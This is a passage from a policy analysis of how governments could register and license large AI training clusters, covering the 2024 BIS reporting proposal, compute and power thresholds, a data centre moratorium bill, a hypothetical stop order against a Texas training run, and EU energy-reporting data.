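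BIS acted under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the country's defence. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models, so an owner of a large cluster who wasn't known as a developer may never have received it. The law keeps the answers confidential, but comments from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, give some idea of the questions. SIIA wanted more open-ended answers on safety measures and outside evaluators, and less focus on a pause in development, so BIS had apparently asked companies about pausing.

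In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). It dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. An American company would have had to email BIS if it was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or conducting a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have had to do this every quarter and include its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had thirty days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

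BIS expected the rule to cover at most fifteen companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Business groups thought this was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need engineers, model testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand, and it asked for one report a year. SIIA and another trade association, in CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), proposed one or two a year. But even at ten times BIS's estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work, which is little for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. Most of the effort would also go into the questions about models, since a company already knows how many chips it has and where they are.

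The Chamber and CCIA made a better point when they said it was unclear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared. BIS's explanation provided for a short notification when nothing had changed, but the rule itself tied the duty to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster. On a strict reading, a company might never have had to report a cluster it finished in 2023.

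The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, asked BIS to add clusters as a topic for its questions, because the four topics listed in the proposal all concerned models. BIS could have asked about other things, but the proposed rule didn't require it to ask even where a cluster was.

BIS hadn't made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the work stopped. The revocation didn't affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order such reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's survey powers. But a register meant to support a halt probably needs its own statute, because a power to study the defence industry is a weak basis for ordering a company to stop.

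### Who must register

The owner, the operator and the user of a cluster can be three different companies, so the rule has to say which one must register it. At a site like Meta's Hyperion, a duty on the owner would fall mostly on outside investors. A duty on the user would work there, but a developer that rents from several providers may not know where all its chips are. The operator, the company that runs the machines, is the best choice because it can count them and switch them off. That would be Meta at Hyperion, Amazon at New Carlisle and SpaceX at Colossus. If a developer leases the machines and hires a contractor to run them, the rule should hold both responsible, since otherwise each could say that the other was the operator.

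The entry should also name the owner of the chips and any user of more than half of the compute, a threshold the drafter can borrow from BIS. If the main user has to confirm the entry, the government gets two accounts of every partner-built cluster. When a company owns the cluster it uses, the government gets only one, so the second has to come from whoever sold the chips. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed that chipmakers report large purchases and the buyer's identity to BIS. BIS now requires this kind of supplier's report for Malaysia, and the proposal would extend it to Texas. For the chips that Google designs itself, the report would have to come from Broadcom or from the factory.

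The 2024 proposal applied to American citizens and residents, and to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so an American company that held a cluster in Norway through a Norwegian subsidiary could have argued that nobody had to report it. A French company that owned a cluster in Virginia directly could have made a similar argument. A new rule could avoid both problems by covering every cluster on national territory, whoever owns it, and every cluster abroad whose operator has a domestic parent.

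### What counts as one cluster

Under the 2023 order, a company with 160,000 H100s in one building had a reportable cluster, but a company with 80,000 in each of two towns did not, even if it trained a single model on all of them. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by counting all machines "transitively connected" by a fast network as one cluster. If building A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

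The proposal didn't explain how to measure the link, so the 300 Gbit/s could refer to one chip's connection or to all the traffic between two buildings. An H100 server usually has a 400 Gbit/s connection for each of its eight chips. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 counts sites together if their network lets them operate as one, without setting a number. That is harder to evade but also harder to apply, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document the method they use.

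Two unconnected clusters can each train a large model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 80,000 H100s perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days. The simplest answer is to add up all the chips that a company and its subsidiaries operate, and to require an entry for every sizeable site once the total passes the threshold. Heim and colleagues likewise place duties on the legal entity instead of the building. The company's total should decide who registers, but each entry should describe a site, because officials enforcing a halt need addresses.

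### Setting the threshold

A drafter can work out the threshold from the training run that the rule is meant to catch. Rearranging the training formula gives

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in ninety days takes about 32,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. It takes about 38,000 at 34 per cent and 60,000 at 21 per cent, so an estimate of cluster size is of little use unless it states the assumed utilisation.

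The order's cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in 34 days at 34 per cent utilisation or 29 days at 40 per cent. A company with 90,000 H100s could therefore have trained a reportable model in about a month on a cluster that it didn't have to report. If it hid the run, the government would have had no record of the hardware to raise suspicion.

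To catch every cluster that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the drafter should assume an efficient developer with plenty of time. Epoch AI puts the top of the typical range for utilisation at 50 per cent and expects little gain from runs longer than nine months. At 50 per cent utilisation for nine months, about 8,600 H100s are enough. A reasonable round number for the threshold would be 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is a tenth of the order's threshold.

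The table compares some possible thresholds. The last column gives the maximum number of clusters that could meet each one, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide at the end of 2025. It assumes that all of them sat in clusters exactly at the threshold. The real numbers would be far smaller, since the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips each.

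| Threshold | H100s | Operations in ninety days at 40% utilisation | Most clusters that could exist worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 16-bit | 100,000 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 120 to 160 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 8-bit | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 240 to 320 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, 16-bit | 10,000 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,200 to 1,600 |
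| 12 million aggregate TPP (remote access rule) | 760 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 16,000 to 21,000 |

The BIS limit of 12 million TPP is about 130 times lower than the order's threshold. It suits a rule about customers from a few countries, but it would be a heavy burden as a general duty to register. Under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, buyers could have ordered up to about 1,700 H100s with only a notification. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports the government's view that most orders were smaller, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. A threshold of 10,000 would exempt nearly all of them.

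The two lines for 10<sup>20</sup> differ because a chip's speed depends on numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The 2024 proposal counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a precision, so the threshold could mean 100,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. BIS did settle two other questions that can each double the result. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros. Stating the threshold in TPP removes the ambiguity over precision, because an H100's TPP is about the same at both precisions. 10,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 160 million.

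A more basic objection is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat, while a smaller but better model could be far more dangerous. The Center, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, wanted thresholds based on a model's performance. Those may well be better for deciding which models need safety tests, but they can't work for a cluster register, because the cluster exists months before there is a model to test and officials need the entry before the run begins.

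### What the entry should contain

The order asked for location and computing power. MIRI's letter has a much longer list, and a register meant for a halt could take most of its fields from it:

- the address of the site and of any site linked to it
- the operator, the owner of the chips and the main user
- the number of chips of each type and the network that connects them
- the site's power use and its contracts for more electricity
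- planned expansions, and any chips sold or scrapped, with the buyer's name
- the share of compute that went to training in the last quarter
- who can shut the machines down, from where, and in what steps

Officials can use the chip count and the network to estimate the largest training run the site could support. Electricity contracts are useful because a company signs them long before the chips arrive. Without the record of sales, a company could remove 20,000 chips from its entry and nobody would know where they had gone.

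The least reliable field is the split of the cluster's use between training and other work. MIRI concedes that a cloud provider would have to find out what its customers are doing. Even a company that trains on its own chips can switch them from answering users to training within days, so last quarter's figure is a poor guide to current use. The figure would still be useful later, because reporting a false one would be an offence and the cluster's logs could expose it.

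Shutdown instructions matter more than they appear to. MIRI cites a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because there was no single switch, even though the operator presumably wanted the power off as fast as possible. If a government has to halt a run against the operator's wishes, it needs to know in advance where the switches are and which of the operator's or landlord's staff can reach them.

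### How often, and who can see it

The American proposal would have told BIS about the Texas run before it started. A company planning to start on 1 February 2027 would have had to include the run in its notification of 15 October 2026, which covered plans up to mid-April, and to answer BIS's questions within thirty days of receiving them. If notifications had been due only once a year, in July, the six months they covered would have ended in mid-January. The company could then have started the run in February, finished in May and told BIS in July.

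Quarterly notification can come too late when a company changes its plans. If the company decided on the run on 16 January, the day after a deadline, its next notification would fall on 15 April, the run's seventy-fourth day. MIRI therefore recommended that companies also report unplanned runs above the threshold promptly, for example within a business week. It said this would remove the temptation to start a risky run just after sending a report. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also asked for these extra reports. MIRI also wanted the interval between regular reports to follow the typical length of a large run, so that companies would report more often if runs became shorter.

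Hardware changes more slowly than training plans, and a cluster of this size takes many months to build, so quarterly updates on construction are enough. A change of main user should be reported within a week, because it can turn a rented cluster into one used by its owner, as would happen if SpaceX took back Colossus 1 from Anthropic.

Industry and safety groups largely agreed on confidentiality. The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA wanted a clear exemption from public-records requests, and CCIA and SIIA thought email was too insecure. SIIA explained that a company might encrypt a file and send the password in a separate email, which doesn't protect the file from an attacker who can read the inbox. It suggested an online portal and an isolated system for the data. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy, with cybersecurity details and the location of model weights in the highest, test results that trusted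 agencies could share in the middle, and harmless general information in the lowest.

MIRI's levels would suit a cluster register. Epoch AI already publishes the location and estimated size of the largest sites, so hiding their addresses would achieve little. The shutdown instructions should be kept confidential, because a saboteur could use them as easily as an official could.

Treating everything as secret would also hinder a halt agreed between governments. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing or disclosing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Under a similar clause, the United States might have an accurate list of its clusters but be unable to show it to China. A new statute should state which entries the government may share with treaty partners and on what terms.

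Employees also need a way to report to BIS directly, and Chaudhry and IAPS both proposed such a channel for staff of AI companies. If registration were required, staff could also report a company's failure to register.

### Spread-out training and better algorithms

A fixed threshold weakens over time because developers can split training across sites, train more slowly, or use methods developed after the legislature passed the rule.

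Slow links used to make training across distant sites inefficient. Researchers have been developing methods that need far less traffic, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are merged. As these methods improve, sites with slow connections can work on the same run, so a rule that sets a minimum network speed will miss more of the clusters that matter. The 2024 proposal made this problem worse by raising the minimum from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. BIS presumably included a network speed to exclude large collections of ordinary computers. A list of AI chips like the one in the export rules would exclude them without depending on the network.

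A developer could also rent from several companies. If it trained on 40,000 H100s at each of three providers, none would reach the order's threshold, though the total would be 120,000. With a threshold of 10,000, all three would register and name the developer if it was their main user. But if the developer used less than half of each provider's chips, no registration would name it. MIRI asked for information on large customers below the reporting threshold because their purchases may be a sign of evasion. It is simpler to also require the developer to add up its own use across providers.

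The cluster threshold is set in operations per second, but a model's danger depends more on the total number of operations used to train it. A company just under the threshold can reach the same total by training for longer. A rule can require registration both from anyone who operates more than 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second of computing capacity and from anyone who expects to use more than, say, 10<sup>25</sup> operations on one model, wherever the chips are. The total should include later training stages such as reinforcement learning, as California's SB 53 already requires.

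Better algorithms are harder to deal with. According to MIRI's letter, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that rate has held since October 2023, when President Biden signed the order, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train then would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in December 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could train it in about five months. The largest training runs have also kept growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, while the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous model falls further below it.

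BIS and MIRI drew opposite conclusions from these trends. BIS wrote that updating the threshold might limit the number of companies covered, which implies raising it, while MIRI wanted BIS to lower it as methods improved. The choice depends on what the register is for. A government that only wants to follow the leading developers can let the threshold rise with the largest runs, but one that wants to be able to halt all training beyond some level of capability has to lower it, or smaller companies will be able to pass that level undetected while the leaders are paused.

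Legislatures change numbers slowly. CCIA wanted BIS to leave adequate time for consultation before any change to the reporting process, but the necessary compute halves in eight months, which is less time than a year of consultation would take. The law could include a schedule that lowers the threshold by a fixed share each year unless the agency publishes its reasons for keeping it unchanged. The agency would still need to review the schedule regularly, because the rate of improvement could change, and it could use the register's data on how large clusters and runs had become.

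### Registers of chips and registers of clusters

International proposals set much lower size thresholds. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Countries would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in facilities that an international body monitors. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, draw about as much power as sixteen American homes, and would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40 per cent utilisation.

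A threshold of 16 makes sense as a way of accounting for chips, though it seems absurdly low for a rule about dangerous models. Suppose a country has bought two million H100s and declares clusters containing one million. If the treaty covers only clusters above 10,000 chips, the country can say the other million are in smaller clusters, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. If the threshold is 16, hardly any chips can legitimately go undeclared. But universities, hospitals and small companies with two or three servers would then come under an international treaty. By the same calculation as in the table, up to a million clusters could fall within its scope.

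A chip register would avoid the need to define a cluster. The chipmaker would record each chip's serial number at sale, and every later owner would report where the chip is and when they resell or scrap it. A company could not avoid registration by spreading its chips over many buildings, because each chip would have its own entry. The register would need millions of entries, which governments that register every car could easily manage. Governments would have few chipmakers to deal with, though resellers would be more difficult.

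Chaudhry's proposal is a compromise between the two kinds of register. It would record individual chips, but only those in clusters that met the order's definition of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in a single data centre. A chip would therefore leave the register when it moved to a smaller site, which is when officials would most want to track it. Chaudhry partly makes up for this by also requiring chipmakers to report large sales, owners of large clusters to report large resales, and data centres to report their hardware. It would be simpler to start with the chipmakers' sales records and keep every chip on the list.

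For a halt within one country, a register of clusters above about 10,000 H100s would probably be enough, because the training runs that matter first are at large sites and the government can order searches on its own territory. A treaty needs something closer to a complete count of chips, since no government can search another's territory at will. Either kind of register would miss chips sold before it began unless owners had to declare the chips they already had. A government that wanted to train in secret would leave some of those chips out of its declaration, so other governments would have to check the declaration against chipmakers' old sales records.

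## Licensing the facility

A company that needs a licence for its cluster must wait for permission before switching it on, meet the licence's conditions, and stop running the cluster if the authority revokes the licence. If it only had to register the cluster, it could switch it on as soon as it had sent the form.

A register would have given officials the address and chip count of the cluster of 160,000 H100s in Texas when they wanted to stop the run. A licence would also have given them legal grounds to stop it and an operator who had rehearsed doing so. Both would apply whether or not the company had customers.

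### Proposals since 2023

Microsoft, which would itself have needed a licence, made one of the early proposals. *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, called for licensing developers of highly capable models and operators of the data centres they used. Microsoft wanted to define such models by training compute at first and by capabilities later. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps comply with export controls. They would also share information about threats with developers and a regulator, and might have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Developers would have to give advance notice of large training runs.

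Microsoft also briefly addressed the ownership gap. A developer would have to "know the cloud" it used and could run its own cloud if it met the same standards, so a company that trained on its own chips would need the same licence as a cloud provider. But the document is inconsistent about which sites need a licence. One passage mentions data centres used for "testing or deployment" of powerful models, while a chart covers "training and deployment". The first wording might exclude sites that only train models, the kind a halt mainly concerns.

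Heim and colleagues more tentatively suggest that governments may need to license compute providers as they license operators of critical infrastructure, but they don't give a threshold. They are more specific about what providers could do once the government had the necessary powers. For example, a provider could pause a run that used more compute than the developer's approval allowed, and the developer could appeal or correct the problem.

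Groups that want a halt have tended to propose limits on models or training runs. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists its conditions as no AIs that improve AIs, none that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. The blogger objects that these conditions are costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. The conditions are also hard to write into a facility license, because an inspector can count chips but has to look at the research itself to find out whether AI is improving AI.

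The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a pause on training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, with American oversight and licensing to follow within about a year. The Texas run is half that size, so it might go ahead. However, the essay counts compute more strictly than most laws do, and includes the compute that other AI models used to produce training data.

*Keep the Future Human* also describes a licence enforced by the hardware. A regulator would permit a limited amount of training or inference at a time, after which the chips would need new permission. The regulator could then turn a model off by withholding permission. On a company-owned cluster, this would work without the operator's cooperation, but only if the chips check for permission in a way the owner can't disable.

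The MIRI researchers' draft treaty, with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, amounts to facility licensing at a very small scale.

### The moratorium bill and its 20-megawatt threshold

A bill now in Congress defines the sites it covers regardless of whether they have customers. Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate in March. A House version, H.R. 9442, followed in June, and LegiScan lists the two as the same bill.

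The bill defines an AI data centre as the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, that the same company or group owns or operates. The site can have one occupant or many, but it must meet one of two tests. Either it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or it has a power capacity above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Amazon's site for Anthropic, Meta's Prometheus and SpaceX's Colossus would all qualify, whoever uses the chips.

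To convert megawatts into training compute, one needs the power per chip, which is about 1.25 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server. Adding a fifth for networking, storage and cooling gives 1.5 kilowatts, so

number of chips = 20,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 13,300

training compute = 13,300 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 7.8 million s × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The figure is for ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation, and is about four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and less than half of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The 100-megawatt row matches the size in a proposal from the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, to make data centres of that size pay the full extra cost of their electricity (MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026)).

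| Site power | H100s | FLOP in ninety days | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 MW | 3,200 | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 20 MW | 13,300 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 22 days | 7 months |
| 48 MW | 32,000 | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100 MW | 66,700 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 days | 43 days |
| 240 MW (the Texas run) | 160,000 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 days | 18 days |

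A power threshold allows more training as chips improve. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, do about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 for less than twice the power. A 20-megawatt site full of them could perform 7 or 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in ninety days.

The rack test is easy to avoid. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a company could put one in each rack, cool them with air and stay below 20 kilowatts, though it would need a bigger building and longer cables. The words "at scale" would probably still cover the site, but the bill doesn't specify a number of chips. The power test might also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that isn't used for AI.

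The bill would forbid building and upgrading AI data centres but not running them. Meta would have to stop work on Hyperion, while the Texas company could continue training. To end the ban, Congress would have to expressly lift it and pass laws on a long list of subjects, including government approval of AI products before release, job losses, electricity bills and local consent.

In the meantime the Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each site. These reports would cover energy, water, noise, wages and "all financial vehicles involved in the operation", which might reveal who was behind a leased cluster, but they would not have to cover chips, users or training runs. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits, but the bill sets no fines.

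ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes this approach. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that developers would put the money into better algorithms and run them in the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent would now cost $73. They also expect American companies to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and call a ban by one country unilateral disarmament. They prefer international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

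The point about existing sites seems right, since the bill leaves those running. The point about moving abroad is weaker, because the bill would also stop exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. But probably no country has such laws, so American companies could not supply a data centre in Britain or Japan from the day the bill passed. A licence would give companies less reason to leave than the bill would, because they could still build and train if they met its conditions.

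Leading and incoming House Democrats called in November for a national moratorium on data centre construction, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Voters had just approved restrictions on data centres in nearly all of the 40 places that voted on them, MeriTalk reports. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump would presumably veto a moratorium, since he wants data centres even on public land (American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026)). A licensing law could still use the moratorium bill's definition of a site, but forbid operating one without a permit rather than building one.

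### What reactor licensing shows

American law forbids anyone to operate a nuclear power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The requirement applies whether the operator owns the reactor or runs it for somebody else. The licence sets technical limits, and if an important safety system fails, the operator has to shut the reactor down within a fixed time without waiting for an order. NRC inspectors are based at every plant.

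The NRC can also order a shutdown before an accident happens. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. A licence for AI sites should likewise let officials act as soon as a site breaks one of its conditions, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would first have to prove that a model is dangerous.

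Reactor licensing is slow, however. SoftwareSeni's *The Regulatory Roadmap for Nuclear Powered Data Centres in the United States*, a software company's guide, advises developers to allow 18 to 24 months for a reactor design that the NRC has already certified, and another 24 to 36 for any other design. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, which is about elevenfold in 18 months. An AI authority would have to work much faster, though it could copy the NRC's practice of certifying a standard design once. A licence that nobody could obtain in time would in effect be a moratorium, though some people who want a halt might welcome the delay.

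A reactor also stays where it is, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them to another country, which Microsoft's blueprint calls "currently trivial". Closing one site therefore doesn't stop a company from continuing the same run elsewhere, so an order to stop the run has to cover every large site at once.

### A model licence

These terms would cover a self-owned cluster and a rented one in the same way. The numbers are starting points.

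1. Nobody may operate a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents without a licence. Linked sites under common control count as one. The operator of any other data centre above 20 megawatts must show that it is below the limit.
2. The operator applies at least six months before the first chips arrive. It declares the planned capacity, the owner of the chips and every user of more than a tenth of the compute. The chip supplier and the power company confirm the figures.
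3. The authority decides within ninety days. If it misses the deadline, the site may open to answer users' requests but may not train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until the authority has decided.
4. The operator gives thirty days' notice of any run that it expects to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with the dates, the chips and the total. The authority may object. A run may not exceed its declared total without new notice.
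5. Inspectors may enter at any time and read the cluster's logs.
6. The operator keeps a written procedure for stopping any run within two hours while other services continue. It names the people responsible, and rehearses the procedure every year in front of an inspector.
7. The authority may suspend the permission to train, or the whole licence, for a false declaration, an unannounced run, refused access or a failed rehearsal that the operator does not promptly repeat with success. It must suspend all large runs when the government has ordered a general halt under a statute or treaty.
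8. The operator may appeal to a court, which must hear the case within ten days. The suspension applies in the meantime.

The 20-megawatt figure is meant to help officials find sites. A power company knows how much electricity it has agreed to supply, and it has no stake in the AI model being trained. This doesn't work for a site that generates all its own power, but that site would normally need an environmental permit, which also leaves a record.

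Defining the covered sites by chips and power also avoids disputes over what kind of business the operator is in. According to ITEdgeNews' *Kenya's new data centre licence*, Kenya's regulator proposed in 2024 to license data centres under two existing categories of telecommunications licence, depending on whether they built their own connections to the outside. Operators replied that neither category described a company that rents out space for other people's servers. In Rwanda, the utilities regulator's licence, RURA's *Terms and Conditions*, sets minimum rules on information security and lists international standards for data centres and clouds. Licensing data centres is therefore not new, although these licences have purposes other than stopping a training run.

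The cost to operators would be small compared with the hardware. At around $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so ten full-time staff at $300,000 a year each would add about 1 per cent annually. Stopping 160,000 chips for an hour in the yearly rehearsal would lose 160,000 chip-hours, less than 0.05 per cent of the Texas run.

Delay could cost far more. At the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX, a finished site of similar size would lose about $1.25 billion for each month it stood idle. Operators therefore have to apply before the chips arrive, and a missed deadline should restrict only training. Sites that are already running would need temporary licences from the first day, since otherwise most AI services would have to shut down when the law took effect.

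Large companies also find it easier to deal with a licensing authority, because they have lawyers for this work and know the officials. Microsoft was already in the business it proposed to license, having built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 chips in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use by 2023. A threshold of 10,000 H100s exempts small companies, and a start-up that needs more can rent from a licensed site without its own licence, but it would then depend on companies that may compete with it. The law could at least require published criteria and forbid any cap on the number of licences.

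Clause 4 would produce a manageable number of notices. A company with a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete at most about 300 runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in ninety days, and would complete far fewer because it also needs chips to serve users and run small experiments.

Misuse by the government is harder to guard against. A president could threaten the licence of a company whose owner had criticised him, and inspectors could pass trade secrets or customers' data to the intelligence services. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse any access they gain through such a scheme. They note that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and that the US government used surveillance orders in 2022 to obtain data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The fixed grounds in clause 7 and the quick hearing in clause 8 would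 help, and the statute should forbid conditions on the content of a model's output. But a company might still give in to a threat long before a judge heard the case.

In the United States, the licence, like the register, would probably need its own statute, because the emergency economic powers that Heim and colleagues discuss concern only foreign persons.

Other countries could attract developers by not requiring a licence, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Heim and colleagues suggest giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt similar oversight, which could work while the United States and its allies control production of those chips. They warn that this carries significant risks. The licence could also cover sites that American companies' subsidiaries run abroad, as the registration rule should.

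### A stop order in Texas

Suppose the licence had been in force when the Texas company planned its run. To make the case harder, suppose the site also holds 40,000 H100s used to answer users' requests, some of them from hospitals. The company gives notice of the run by 2 January 2027. On 15 March, the run's forty-third day, the government orders a general halt to training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

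The authority sends the same order to every licensed operator. It already knows from the notice on file that the Texas company has such a run, and it doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The engineers save the current weights, as they routinely do in case hardware fails, and cancel the job. They then disconnect the fast network between the training racks and leave the chips in those racks idle until an inspector has visited. The run has done about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a little under half of its planned total.

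Part of the site has to keep running during a halt. The hospitals need the 40,000 chips. The storage has to stay on because losing the weights would destroy evidence and punish a company that had obeyed. Cooling, fire protection, door locks, security monitoring and the logs also have to stay on, or the half-trained model would be easier to steal. The company can manage this only if the training halls have their own power supply and network. That is much easier to arrange before construction than after an order, so the authority should check for it when it reviews the application. The grid operator also needs a warning, because the training halls use about 240 of the site's 300 megawatts and a sudden drop of that size could disturb the supply.

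If the company refuses, the authority can suspend the whole licence, so the company also risks its income from users by continuing the run. The authority can also order the power company to disconnect the training halls, if the statute requires the power company to obey. If the site generates its own electricity, officers have to enter with a court order and use the shutdown plan to find the switches. Even if this takes three days, the run gains only about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3 per cent of its total.

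The company might instead copy the saved weights and continue elsewhere. Other licensed sites would have received the same order, so it would have to use a site below the limit. On 10,000 H100s, the rest of the run would take just over two years. The company could finish in about 190 days if it secretly moved the run to the 40,000 H100s still serving users in Texas, so the halt would depend on inspectors being able to tell training from serving users.

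## Checking what companies declare

To check whether the Texas company has obeyed a halt order, officials start with what it declares. Suppose it declares a site with 200,000 H100s, of which 160,000 are idle and 40,000 are used to answer users' requests. It also declares a maximum power demand of 300 megawatts and no training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations since 15 March. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. For an AI cluster, officials also have to find out what the chips are doing.

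The easiest evidence to get is in records that the company has to file for other reasons. Observing a site from outside takes more work but doesn't require the company's cooperation. Inspecting it requires a legal right to enter and staff who understand the machines.

### Records kept for other purposes

Several governments collect data on data centres, or plan to, because they worry about electricity, water or cyberattacks. Their rules generally require whoever operates the site to report, so they can cover a company that has no cloud customers.

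*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires yearly reports from every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s. It explicitly includes any "enterprise data centre", which serves only the computing needs of the company that operates it. If the Texas site were in Ireland, the company would have to report the site's location, owner, operator and installed power, and the energy and water it used.

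The report doesn't include the number or type of AI chips. An official could work out from the installed power, which would be about 250 megawatts, that the site could run 200,000 H100s. But the same power could run about 140,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which together compute as fast as 360,000 H100s. The reported energy use is better evidence of how busy the site was. At full power the equipment would use 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, so a reported 1.9 terawatt-hours would mean that most of it was working most of the time.

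The reports also come late. Operators file them by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so a training run from February to May 2027 would first affect the figures due in May 2028.

The Commission can see every entry, each member state can see the entries for its own territory, and the public can see only national and EU-wide totals and averages. The Commission also receives developers' notifications under the AI Act, so it could notice a company that operates a 250-megawatt site but has never notified it of a model. It is unclear whether the regulation allows officials to use the energy data for that. The regulation does require the Commission to keep each site's data confidential, which would be a problem if the EU had to prove to China that it was complying with a treaty.

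Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed identical versions of that confidentiality clause, and that the Commission adopted the text almost word for word. Several legal scholars told them that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, report that thirty-five members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to drop it. People close to the matter say the Commission's internal view is that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's data.

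By April 2026 only 36 per cent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered 80 per cent of the data reliable. If the unreliable data are spread evenly, the database has usable figures for fewer than three in ten eligible sites. Because most sites hadn't reported, an official can't treat a missing entry as a sign of a hidden cluster.

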